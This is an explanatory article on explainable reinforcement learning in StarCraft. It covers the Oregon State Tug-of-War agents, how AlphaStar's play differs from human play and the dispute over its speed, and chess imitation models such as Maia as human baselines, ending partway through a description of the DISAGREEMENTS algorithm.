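# Training StarCraft agents to explain how their decisions differ from human decisions

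## What is the agent asked to explain, and why use StarCraft?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to score better. Agents trained this way have become strong at strategy games, and they sometimes win with moves that no experienced human would make. Explainable reinforcement learning is research on how to get reasons for such agents' decisions. The narrower problem here arises when an agent and a person choose differently in the same game situation, and the person wants to know why the agent did not do what a human would have done.

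StarCraft, a science-fiction war game, is the test case. No known agent explains how its play in the full game differs from human play. The evidence comes from simplified StarCraft games, from comparisons between artificial agents, and from chess and Go.

### The game

Blizzard Entertainment released the first StarCraft in 1998, and most of the work on explanation uses its sequel, StarCraft II. In the usual two-player match, each side starts with a base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. Players spend these resources on more workers, buildings, an army, and research that makes units stronger, and they win by destroying the other side's buildings. Spending on the economy leaves less for the army, so a player who invests in growth will have more resources in five minutes but is easier to defeat now. Much of StarCraft strategy is judging how much to invest in growth without becoming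 too weak to survive an attack.

That judgement depends on what the opponent is doing, but players see only the ground near their own units and buildings, and a "fog of war" hides the rest. To find out whether an attack is coming, a player has to scout by sending a unit to look, and what the scout saw starts to go out of date once it leaves or dies. Researchers call this partial information, and chess and Go do not have it.

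There are no turns either. Both players act at once, and the original game advances 24 times a second, as Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, point out, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds. They also try to count the choices. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a time, and a game lasts about 80 moves. A StarCraft player with 50 to 200 units, each with around ten possible actions, has somewhere between $10^{50}$ and $10^{200}$ combinations of orders available at any instant, and a 25-minute game has about 36,000 instants. (Most of those combinations are orders that no sensible player would give.)

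People cope by working on several time scales. Players talk about "macro", which means growing the economy and producing the right army at the right time, and "micro", which means steering individual units in a fight. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a strategic plan lasts about three minutes, a tactical one about thirty seconds, and a unit-control decision about one second. DeepMind's AlphaStar has since reached Grandmaster level in the full game, so their verdict that humans play far better than machines is out of date.

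### Policies, rewards and action values

A policy is the rule a human or machine player uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A reward is a number that the game returns to the agent, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The research paper *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced a software interface between the game and learning agents. It uses a simple reward for the full game, based on whether the agent wins, loses or ties.

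The reward arrives only at the end of the game, so the agent needs some way to judge its earlier decisions. Many agents use an action value, or Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy. Suppose an agent has one decision left before the final battle, whether to defend or attack, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In practice games it has won 70% of the time after defending and 40% after attacking, so the action values are 0.7 and 0.4. A policy that picks the action with the highest value will defend.

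Now go back one step, to a decision about whether to save money, and suppose that saving leads to the situation just described. Saving earns nothing by itself, but the best action that follows is worth 0.7. If the agent currently puts the value of saving at 0.5, it moves that estimate part of the way towards 0.7. With a step size of 0.1 the new estimate is 0.52. In symbols, for a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$:

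$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count slightly less (it is 1 in the example). After many of these corrections, the value of a win spreads back to the early decisions that led to it.

The result is a number for each action, with no reason given. If an agent reports that defending is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, a listener still doesn't know what the agent expects to go wrong with the attack. This problem motivates *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020).

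### The Oregon State project

Lin, Lam and Fern worked at Oregon State University, where eight computer science professors received a four-year, $6.5 million grant in 2017 from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The university said the researchers would first train StarCraft "players" to explain their decisions to humans, then move on to applications that DARPA would supply, possibly robots and drones. Alan Fern, who led the project, wanted the explanations to take the form of sentences and visualizations. He argued that nobody would use autonomous systems for critical work without some trust in them, and that explanations were one way to build that trust.

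The grant belonged to a larger DARPA programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust, which is a more demanding standard than trust alone. An explanation that reveals a bad reason should lower the user's trust, and it has then done its job. The Oregon State team seems to have moved in this direction. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, from December 2021, gives the aim of the team's studies as finding bugs in the agent, above all dubious decisions that lose games. If an agent expects a damaged base to recover, for instance, and the rules do not allow repairs, then a person with no training in AI can spot the mistake, provided that the expectation is on display. (By then the university gave the size of the grant as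 $7.1 million, and DARPA had extended the funding by a year.)

The researchers used StarCraft partly because people who can judge its play are easy to find. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, ask who would be qualified to assess an AI system that flies aircraft. For StarCraft, they could recruit twenty experienced players from the students of one university. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues point out that the game also has mature replay tools and professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, whom audiences already value for their explanations. StarCraft also requires planning against an opponent in real time with partial information, and the team expected progress on those demands to carry over to robots and drones. That is more a hope than a finding, and at the end of 2021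 Fern and his colleague Margaret Burnett were still looking for partners in fields such as agriculture, energy and robotics.

Penney and colleagues could not at first find an agent that played well enough, so for the 2017 study they used a replay of two human professionals and told the participants that one of the players was an AI.

### From the full game to strategic tasks

Researchers could already train agents on small StarCraft II scenarios, but these were mostly exercises in unit control. In one of the mini-games that came with *StarCraft II*, the agent starts with nine marines and must repeatedly kill four enemy units called roaches while keeping as many marines alive as it can.

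*Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Pocius, Neal and Fern, 2019) argues that such tasks are a poor place to study explanation, because a single decision in them usually has little effect on the final result, which leaves little to explain. For example, a truthful explanation of why a marine took half a step to the left would concern only the next half-second. These tasks also tend to copy a human player's mouse-and-keyboard actions, and a long series of clicks has no built-in units, such as "expand" or "defend", that could be used to write an explanation people would want to read. The full game has many such units, but Pocius and colleagues considered it too difficult for the training methods they had.

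Pocius and colleagues built three intermediate tasks. In the first, the agent has five soldiers and picks which of four enemy groups to attack next. In the second, it divides its resources between immediate troops, buildings that produce troops steadily, and economic growth, while the troops attack without further orders. The third has fog of war, so two agents build armies out of sight of each other. Each of three strategies beats one of the others, and an agent can give up a turn of building to scout the enemy base or block the enemy's scout. Pocius and colleagues produced explanations only for the first task. Their method has designers split the reward into labelled kinds, such as damage to a particular type of enemy. Erwig, Fern and colleagues had proposed this idea earlier in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*.

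The case against unit control is a judgement about what people would find informative, which Pocius and colleagues did not test on people. The judgement is plausible, but agents may differ from humans partly in how they handle units, and a purely strategic task cannot show that difference. There are also still few tasks between small scenarios and the full game. *Two-Bridge* (2026) presents a new set of StarCraft II maps for that middle range.

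### The rules of Tug-of-War

In its later work, the Oregon State group most often used Tug-of-War, a two-player game it built on the StarCraft II engine. Lin and colleagues give the fullest account of the rules.

The map has two horizontal lanes, top and bottom. Each player has a base at one end of each lane, and the first player to destroy either of the opponent's bases wins. The game runs in 30-second waves. Before each wave, a player chooses one lane and how many production buildings of each type to buy for it. Every building then produces one unit at the start of every wave for the rest of the game, which makes early purchases powerful. A building in place for wave 10 will have produced 31 units by wave 40. The units automatically walk down their lane, fight whatever they meet, and attack the enemy base when they reach it.

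Of the three unit types, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. The types differ in price, and each player receives a fixed income at the start of every wave. A player can raise that income by saving up for as many as three pylons, which are expensive economic buildings. If all the bases are still standing after 40 waves (20 minutes), the player who owns the base with the lowest health loses. The agent's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lin and colleagues set the discount at 0.9999, so a win forty decisions away still counts for about 0.996. An action value is therefore close to an estimated probability of winning.

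This game keeps much of StarCraft's core strategy. A player must still choose between spending now and growing richer, and guess where the opponent will attack. Each decision offers tens to thousands of possible purchases, and *Beyond Value* (2022), a later study of an agent in the same game, reports tens to hundreds of units on the map at once. Chance plays a small part in the fights.

Tug-of-War leaves out micro, the three races, the choice of where to build, and exploration. It also removes nearly all of the fog of war, so both players see every unit and building, and only the opponent's unspent money is hidden. Players could calculate that from the known prices and incomes, although Lin and colleagues doubt that a person could do so quickly during play. Results from Tug-of-War therefore provide little evidence about scouting or reasoning under partial information. Human and agent also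 get different information, since a person watches the battle continuously while the agent receives only one list of numbers just before each wave (building counts, base health, and the troops in each quarter of each lane).

Tug-of-War has another drawback as a game from a single laboratory. It presumably has nothing comparable to StarCraft II's tournaments and large stores of recorded matches, so it is hard to say what a good human player would do in it. One later study in the project, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022), used a different game from StarCraft. In that study, people ranked agents that played a four-in-a-row board game.

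### Explaining a decision and explaining a difference

The 2017 plan was for agents that explain their decisions. Explaining how a decision differs from a human's is a separate task, and an agent could fail at it even if it explains its own decisions well.

A Tug-of-War agent might spend all its money on Marines in the top lane when an experienced player would have saved for a pylon. If asked why, the agent might answer that enemy Immortals are approaching its top base. That could be true and still puzzle the player, who also saw the Immortals but thought the base would hold. The agent and the player disagree about how much damage the base will take or how much a pylon is worth at that stage, and the answer has to identify that disagreement. This requires a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" The alternative action is called the foil.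 Here, the foil is the human's choice to save for a pylon.

Most work on contrastive explanation compares an agent's choice with another from the agent's own list of options. Lin and colleagues come closer to a comparison with human decisions in one Tug-of-War example. The agent loses a base, and they compare its choice with the purchase they think it should have made. This comparison relies on the researchers' own opinion of a single position.

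Doing this systematically requires three things, one of which is a human baseline to represent "the human decision" in the comparison. The baseline can be a person's actual choice, statistics from replays, or an imitation model, which is trained on records of human play to predict what a human would do next. The choice of people matters as much as the choice of method, since a beginner and a professional would often disagree.

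The next requirement is a way to find the differences that matter. A situation in which two policies choose different actions is a disagreement state, and with thousands of possible purchases, nearly every situation will count as one. Many of these disagreements, such as whether to buy four Marine buildings or five, are rarely worth explaining. Peters, Esfandiari and West show that features of StarCraft II replays can distinguish human from machine play, but a feature can do this without affecting who wins. Filtering by the gap between the agent's own action values, $Q(s, a_{\text{agent}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}})$, would pick out the choices that the agent rates as important, but it can undervalue human plans because the second term is the value of making the human's move and then letting the *agent* play on. If the human saves for a pylon and the agent's policy would spend the savings one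 wave later, the agent will rate saving as worthless, even if the plan would work when the human carried it out.

Finally, the agent explains why it chose differently from the human. This explanation should be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. The danger is that the agent will rationalize, giving a plausible reason without access to the cause. A rationalization can match a faithful explanation word for word, so a reader cannot tell them apart by how convincing they sound. The distinction matters most when agent and human disagree, because the agent may have found something that people have missed or may be wrong, and a good rationalization would make both cases look like insight.

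## How do StarCraft agents play differently from people?

AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the full game of StarCraft II, played enough games against people that players could debate its style match by match. DeepMind tested two main versions. The first beat two professionals in December 2018. The second played on Blizzard's public server in 2019, under tighter limits on what it could see and how fast it could act, and reached Grandmaster, the top league. Both versions played with the maps and rules of that time, and newer agents may not play the same way.

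### Training on human games, then against machines

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained the second version on 971,000 replays (recorded matches) from players in the top 22% of the rankings. A neural network had to predict each action a player took from everything that player had seen and done so far. For every decision, the network outputs probabilities for what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next, and training raises the probability of what the player did. The team then trained it further on 16,000 replays of games won at a very high level.

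This imitation model ranked above 84% of human players before it received any reward for winning. It could also serve as a human baseline.

People open StarCraft games in many different ways, and an agent that learns only from wins and losses may settle on one opening and stop using the others. To prevent this, the team gave the network a summary of the strategy from a human game. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings the person made, plus the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. During reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes received one of these summaries at random and earned extra reward for following it. The extra reward for the build order depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the human built a pylon, then a gateway, then a gas extractor, but the agent built the gas extractor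 before the gateway, two substitutions would make the lists match, so the agent would lose a little of the reward.

The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This allowed the agent to start playing differently from people, but training penalized it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In effect, a move that no human would make had to win enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

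One might expect this leash to hold the agent back. In a smaller experiment, with one race and one map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed. They used a rating scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. Without any human data, the agent reached 149. The imitation network alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning that merely started from it reached 1,020. Adding the penalty brought the score to 1,400, and adding the human build orders brought it to 1,540. So most of the improvement over plain imitation appeared only when the team kept pulling the agent back towards human play. (The training runs were short, and a much longer run without human data might have done better than 149.)

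The opponents pulled the other way. AlphaStar trained in a league of agents, and none of them was a person. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of earlier agents. The three main agents, one for each StarCraft race, spent about a third of their games on self-play and half on past members of the league, with harder opponents coming up more often. If agent $A$ is choosing among past opponents, the chance that it meets opponent $B$ is

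$$P(B) \propto \left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

where $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With $p = 1$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time comes up five times as often as one that $A$ beats 90% of the time. Other agents, known as exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

The league therefore rewarded whatever beat other agents. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player, attributed AlphaStar's odd style to this. In DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, he says it has the speed of the best professionals but "strategies and a style that are entirely its own".

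Agents in the earlier version may also have played strangely because of how they were rewarded. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the first matches, each agent in that league had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor. Another might have to win while building more of a particular unit, so the reward its designers chose could partly explain an unusual army.

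### Results against people

In December 2018 the first version of AlphaStar won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg, another race, so he was not at his best. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. In January 2019 MaNa won a live exhibition game against a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do.

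The second version could play all three races. It played under an anonymous account against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which opponent was the machine. The final form played 30 games with each race. The Protoss agent won 25 and reached a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent won 18 and reached 6,048, and the Zerg agent won 18 and reached 5,835. All three were in the Grandmaster league, above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

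AlphaStar's three agents still lost 29 of their 90 games. When Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating formula on TLO's recent matches, it rated him at 6,334, higher than any of the three agents. Anonymity also helped AlphaStar, because opponents couldn't study its games and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly.

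### Where the differences come from

An agent may play differently from a person because its interface gives it different information or controls. It may also execute plans more precisely or evaluate them differently. AlphaStar's games contain examples of each, and some that are hard to classify.

The clearest interface difference was the camera. A human sees one screenful of the battlefield in detail, plus a small overview map, and has to keep choosing where to look. The December version received a list of every unit within sight of its own forces, anywhere on the map, though the fog of war still hid everything else. In one game MaNa built Dark Templars, cloaked attackers that appear on the screen only as a faint shimmer. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who followed the matches, describes how AlphaStar began building Observers, which can detect cloaked units, as soon as the Dark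 Templars came into range. A person might have missed the shimmer or been looking elsewhere, and kept building soldiers. The two players would then have acted differently because only AlphaStar knew about the Dark Templars, even if they agreed on strategy.

Execution mattered most in the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar favoured Stalkers, early ranged units that can "blink" a short distance in or out of a fight. It kept building them even though MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. It attacked MaNa's army with three groups at once, repeatedly moving in and pulling back until it had worn down the Immortals and won. Irpan thought the army looked like "pure defiance of common sense" and suspected that it might only work with superhuman control.

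Agents sometimes execute well by using tricks that people could easily copy. In the interview *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (Groot, 2018), Vinyals recalled an earlier agent that had to collect minerals with two Marines in a small practice scenario. It never learned to control them separately. It moved both with the Patrol command, which keeps the distance between them constant, so they collected more minerals on each trip. Vinyals, once a competitive StarCraft player, hadn't known that Patrol did this.

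The number of workers AlphaStar builds is the difference most likely to reflect judgement rather than speed. As Irpan explains, human players often stop adding workers before a base has as many as it can use, because each extra worker brings in less than the last. AlphaStar kept building them, even when this delayed its first expansion to a second base. The extra workers could keep the economy running if a raid killed some of the others. Ordering another worker takes no special speed, so this plan might be just as good for a person, though Irpan left open whether people should adopt it.

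PCGamesN reported that in its matches against TLO, AlphaStar repeatedly marched its army up ramps and did not wall off its base early on. Attacking up a ramp is dangerous for a human player because the units bunch up and can't easily get away. For an agent that can pull every unit back at exactly the right moment, the same attack may be a reasonable risk. It's difficult to tell from the replay alone whether AlphaStar misjudged the danger or correctly judged that it could handle it.

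Some of the differences between AlphaStar and human players were plain mistakes by AlphaStar. In the exhibition game, MaNa kept moving a warp prism, a flying transport, in and out of AlphaStar's sight. AlphaStar repeatedly sent its whole army back and forth in response and never found a better answer. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) offers three possible reasons. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more than its seven days of training, or all the versions may have had flaws like this one that MaNa needed several games to find. Korzekwa leans towards the first two. The amount of training clearly made a difference, since the agents that beat TLO, which had also trained for about a week, lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

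But similar mistakes appeared on the public server in the summer of 2019, in games where people later suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. Korzekwa lists several. The suspected agent trapped its own units in its base with buildings, crowded its army into a bottleneck to chase one well-placed enemy, and stuck with failing tactics. In a game against Lowko, a Dutch player who comments on matches online, it dropped workers into his base to fight his units. This points towards the third explanation, although the players had to guess which accounts were AlphaStar, and people presumably shared the strangest replays.

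The professionals' comments are also mixed. After the December games, TLO said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", while MaNa was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". MaNa's description fits an agent that learned from human games and was still penalized for straying from them. By October he thought AlphaStar had developed its own strategies differently from human players, though he could still spot weaknesses. DeepMind published these remarks in its own announcements, and TLO was by then a member of the team, so harsher opinions may be missing.

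### The dispute over speed

DeepMind argued in its January post that AlphaStar beat the two professionals through better decisions, rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map. It averaged 277 actions per minute across the matches, against 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Its attention also seemed to move around the map roughly 30 times a minute, about as often as a professional's. A version with a camera became almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal rankings.

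Average action rates don't show how fast an agent acts during a fight. According to Irpan, the rules allowed AlphaStar up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 per minute. It could take all 50 in two seconds, a rate of 1,500 per minute, and then wait. Viewers reported seeing bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute. The game's own counter can also count one of AlphaStar's actions as up to three, because selecting a unit, giving an order and picking a target may each add to the total. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to its post conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

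Korzekwa used replays to compare AlphaStar's speed with MaNa's. In their second game, MaNa had the higher peak over five seconds, at 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which accomplished almost nothing. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, while it was choosing targets, moving units out of danger and using special abilities, and it never misclicked.

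For comparison, Korzekwa looked at 15 replays of other professional games. Players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 in combat. After discounting wasted clicks and orders to build things, he could not confirm any human above about 450 in combat. AlphaStar peaked at just under 500 in the slowest of its wins over MaNa, and six times it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match".

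He decided himself which moments counted as combat, and he says he is no expert on the game, but the gap is wide enough that a few wrong labels probably wouldn't close it. DeepMind's strongest evidence, the camera version's near-equal performance, addresses a different complaint. It suggests that AlphaStar could manage without seeing the whole map at once, at least against other agents, but doesn't show how much it gained from its bursts. MaNa thought unit control had decided the games, because there had been few crucial decisions to make.

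DeepMind replied more convincingly by changing the rules. The version that played on the public server had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It acted about 110 milliseconds after seeing something. Each time it looked at the game, it also had to decide when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to react to anything unexpected in between. Vinyals and colleagues compared its speed with that of human players on the server. The figures are in effective actions per minute, which the game counts in a way meant to exclude wasted clicks. The peak is the rate that a player exceeds only 0.1% of the time.

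| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute than people did, but its peaks were lower. Korzekwa points out that a Zerg player can hold down one key to turn a whole row of larvae into soldiers, which produces a huge burst of real but effortless actions. AlphaStar's lower peaks therefore don't prove that it was slower in battle. The server replays he saw are better evidence, because AlphaStar peaked at around 380 actions per minute in them, and not during combat.

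TLO, who had helped set the limits, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He also noticed that it could now miss things when he attacked in several places at once. AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to assign groups to keys beforehand. It could target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can, though it was less precise inside the view. It also received some information as numbers that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a visible enemy unit can fire again. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no accepted standard of fairness for matches like these, and claim only that professionals approved the conditions. That limited claim seems about right. The 2019 results show that an agent without extreme bursts of speed can beat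 nearly everyone, but they don't show that the December version would have beaten MaNa without them.

### Why the source matters for an explanation

If MaNa asked why AlphaStar built Stalkers when he had Immortals, "Because Stalkers win here" would be true for AlphaStar but bad advice for him, because they win only if the player can control three groups at once. A useful answer has to include that condition. If he asked why AlphaStar built extra workers, the answer could be about the game itself, for instance that they replace workers lost to raids, and he could try the plan right away.

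Action values combine the quality of the agent's plan with its skill at controlling units. The value of building a Stalker is an estimate of how well the agent will do if it keeps playing the game itself, so it includes the agent's control in every later battle. A person who saw a high value couldn't tell how much of it came from the plan rather than the control.

Slowing the agent down and retraining it could show which of its choices depend on speed. Vinyals and colleagues did part of this in their smaller experiment, where the standard agent had a rating of 1,540. The rating barely changed when they halved the limit on its actions (1,536), but fell to 1,419 at a quarter of the limit and 1,145 at a tenth. More surprisingly, the agent also got worse when it could act faster, scoring 1,411 with double the limit and 1,392 with no limit. They suggest that a very fast agent may focus on refining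 its control of units and explore fewer strategies. If so, speed affects what an agent learns as well as how well it executes it, and some of AlphaStar's strategic habits may be side effects of its action limit. The experiment recorded ratings against other agents but not which armies each agent built, so it doesn't show whether a slower agent would have stopped building Stalkers.

It is also hard to find out from AlphaStar how good an alternative action would have been. AlphaStar has so many possible actions at each step, about $10^{26}$, that Vinyals and colleagues did not train it to estimate a value for each one. They trained a separate estimate of how well the current situation would turn out, which also used the opponent's view of the game during training, and judged an action by the situation that followed it. AlphaStar doesn't need this estimate to play. So if MaNa wanted to know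 how good his own choice would have been, he couldn't look up a stored value. Someone would have to continue the game from that point with his choice in place of AlphaStar's, and decide whether AlphaStar or a player with human physical limits should take over afterwards.

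## How can an agent's decisions be compared with human decisions?

The simplest human baseline is one person's decision. If a player has just lost to an agent and wants to know why it attacked when she would have waited, her choice is the right one to compare with the agent's, because that is the comparison she is asking about. Her choice is much weaker evidence of what humans in general would do, since other players might choose differently, and so might she on another day.

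Replays give a broader baseline. In a hypothetical early StarCraft situation, 40% of players expand to a second base, 35% build soldiers and 25% research an upgrade. If the agent builds soldiers, it departs from the most common human choice but does what more than a third of players would do. The human decision is therefore a set of probabilities. These vary with skill and style, so researchers have to specify which players they are comparing the agent with.

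Counting people's choices in a situation only works if the situation recurs. This sometimes happens in chess, so *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) could use positions that hundreds of people had faced. Two StarCraft games diverge within seconds, so a researcher would have to group situations under rough descriptions, such as "one base, no army, enemy scouted at two minutes", and the counts would depend on what the descriptions left out. An imitation model avoids this by learning from all the games which features of a situation predict the next action. It can then estimate the probability of each action in a situation nobody has played, though its estimates may be wrong.

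### Maia and its successors

The best-developed imitation models are in chess. Using the neural network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a model called Maia to predict the moves of people on Lichess, a free chess site. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games. The average rating on Lichess is about 1525, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time.

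Each program was tested on how often its first choice matched the move the person had played. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, matched 33% to 41% of moves, depending on its settings and the players. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Maia's worst result was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted players rated 1100, and its best was almost 53%. Each version of Maia did best on players at or slightly above the level it had learned from.

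A half-trained StarCraft agent with an average win rate is probably a poor stand-in for an average player, though it would be an easier way to get a human baseline. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested weakened agents in chess. They limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could look, and every weakened version still matched strong players more often than weak ones. Their strongest version of Stockfish was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player. Leela versions from earlier in training didn't specifically match players of any one skill level either.

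The baseline depends heavily on skill. The versions of Maia for players rated 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in only 65% of positions. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the versions separately, and neighbouring ones could disagree erratically. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Varying the mover's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and varying the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. The table gives the percentage of moves that several of these programs matched.

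| Program | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (deepest search tested) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela (best version on average) | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

No model could bring these percentages close to 100% because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. If someone plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%, the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time.

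The newest models do somewhat better, partly because they use more than the current board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves on a test set where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and Allie, the previous leader, 55.9%. Showing the network the seven previous positions improved its predictions substantially. This history helps because people follow plans that their earlier moves reveal, even though the rules of chess make most of it irrelevant to finding the best move. *Otter* (2026) also uses the time left on the clock. It matched 55.23% of moves, against 47.61% for a version that used only the position. Its reported lead over Maia-2 is less certain, because that comparison relies on Maia-2's published score rather than a fresh test on the same positions. A StarCraft model would presumably need history even more, since the current screen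 doesn't show what the player scouted a minute ago.

Modelling one particular person is harder. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points in move-matching accuracy by retraining Maia on an individual's games, but they needed at least 5,000 games, and 1,000 did not help. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from players who resemble the person being modelled and can work with about 20 games. The percentage of matched moves may be a poor measure of style, though. Other researchers had already shown that a program can recognise a player from a few games, yet when *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to individual players, average accuracy rose by only 0.5%.

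An imitation model also can't be trusted to show why people choose what they do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked at positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer, its rate of finding the best move in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the network contained the information needed for a good move even when it was imitating a weak player. A real beginner may not have seen the threat, so an explanation of the beginner's thinking based on Maia-2's internal activity could easily be wrong,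 even when the predicted move was right.

### Replays for a StarCraft baseline

StarCraft has enough recorded games for a similar model, and researchers have already built much of one. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 million StarCraft II replays are publicly available. Its agents learned from about 1.4 million of these, all from the top 22% of players, without practising in the game. As in Maia-2, the network receives the player's rating during training, so a researcher can later raise or lower it.

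Mathieu and colleagues set the rating input to its maximum because they wanted strong play, and they judged their agents by results against other programs. Using such a model as a human baseline would require running Maia's test on it, to check whether, at a given rating, it predicts what players of that rating do. It would also require defining a match, which is less clear than in chess because two StarCraft players could send the same army to the same place half a second apart. For questions of strategy, it would make more sense to check whether the model predicts the next building or the time of the first attack. The training data also leave out the weaker 78% of players, so the model is of little use as a baseline for beginners.

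Other collections would suit other baselines. For professional play, a natural source is *SC2EGSet* by Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022), which contains 17,895 replays from 55 tournaments between 2016 and 2022. But a StarCraft replay stores the players' commands, and *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024) points out that the tool behind this dataset doesn't run them through the game again, so most of what was on the map is missing. For the original StarCraft, *STARDATA* (2017) reran the replays and provides the complete game state about eight times a second. *SC2Tools* (2025) is newer software for reading StarCraft II replays.

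The age of the replays also matters, because Blizzard has changed the maps and the strength of units over the years. An agent's unusual choice may just be a good response to rules that the players in the replays never played under. Mathieu and colleagues kept to a narrow range of game versions and considered the remaining rule changes small enough to ignore.

### Finding the disagreements that matter

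After choosing a baseline, the next step is to find situations where its decisions differ from the agent's and select a few worth showing. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that does this for two artificial agents.

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm also asks the other agent, the "disagreer", what it would do.
2. If the two choose different actions, the algorithm records a disagreement state. It lets the disagreer take over for a fixed number of steps and stores what happens.
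3. The algorithm rewinds the game to the disagreement state, and the leader carries on with its own choice until the next disagreement.
4. After several games, the agents swap roles. The leader decides where the game goes, so some situations only come up when the other agent leads.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements by how different their consequences were and makes short videos of the top five, leaving out near-duplicates.

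To rank the disagreements, the algorithm compares the last states of the two branches. Agents trained with different rewards may use different scales, so it first converts each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1:

$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

The value that an agent gives to a state, $V(s)$, is its highest converted action value there. Call the leader's value $V^L$ and the disagreer's value $V^D$. If the leader's branch ends in state $s_L$ and the disagreer's in $s_D$, the importance of the disagreement is

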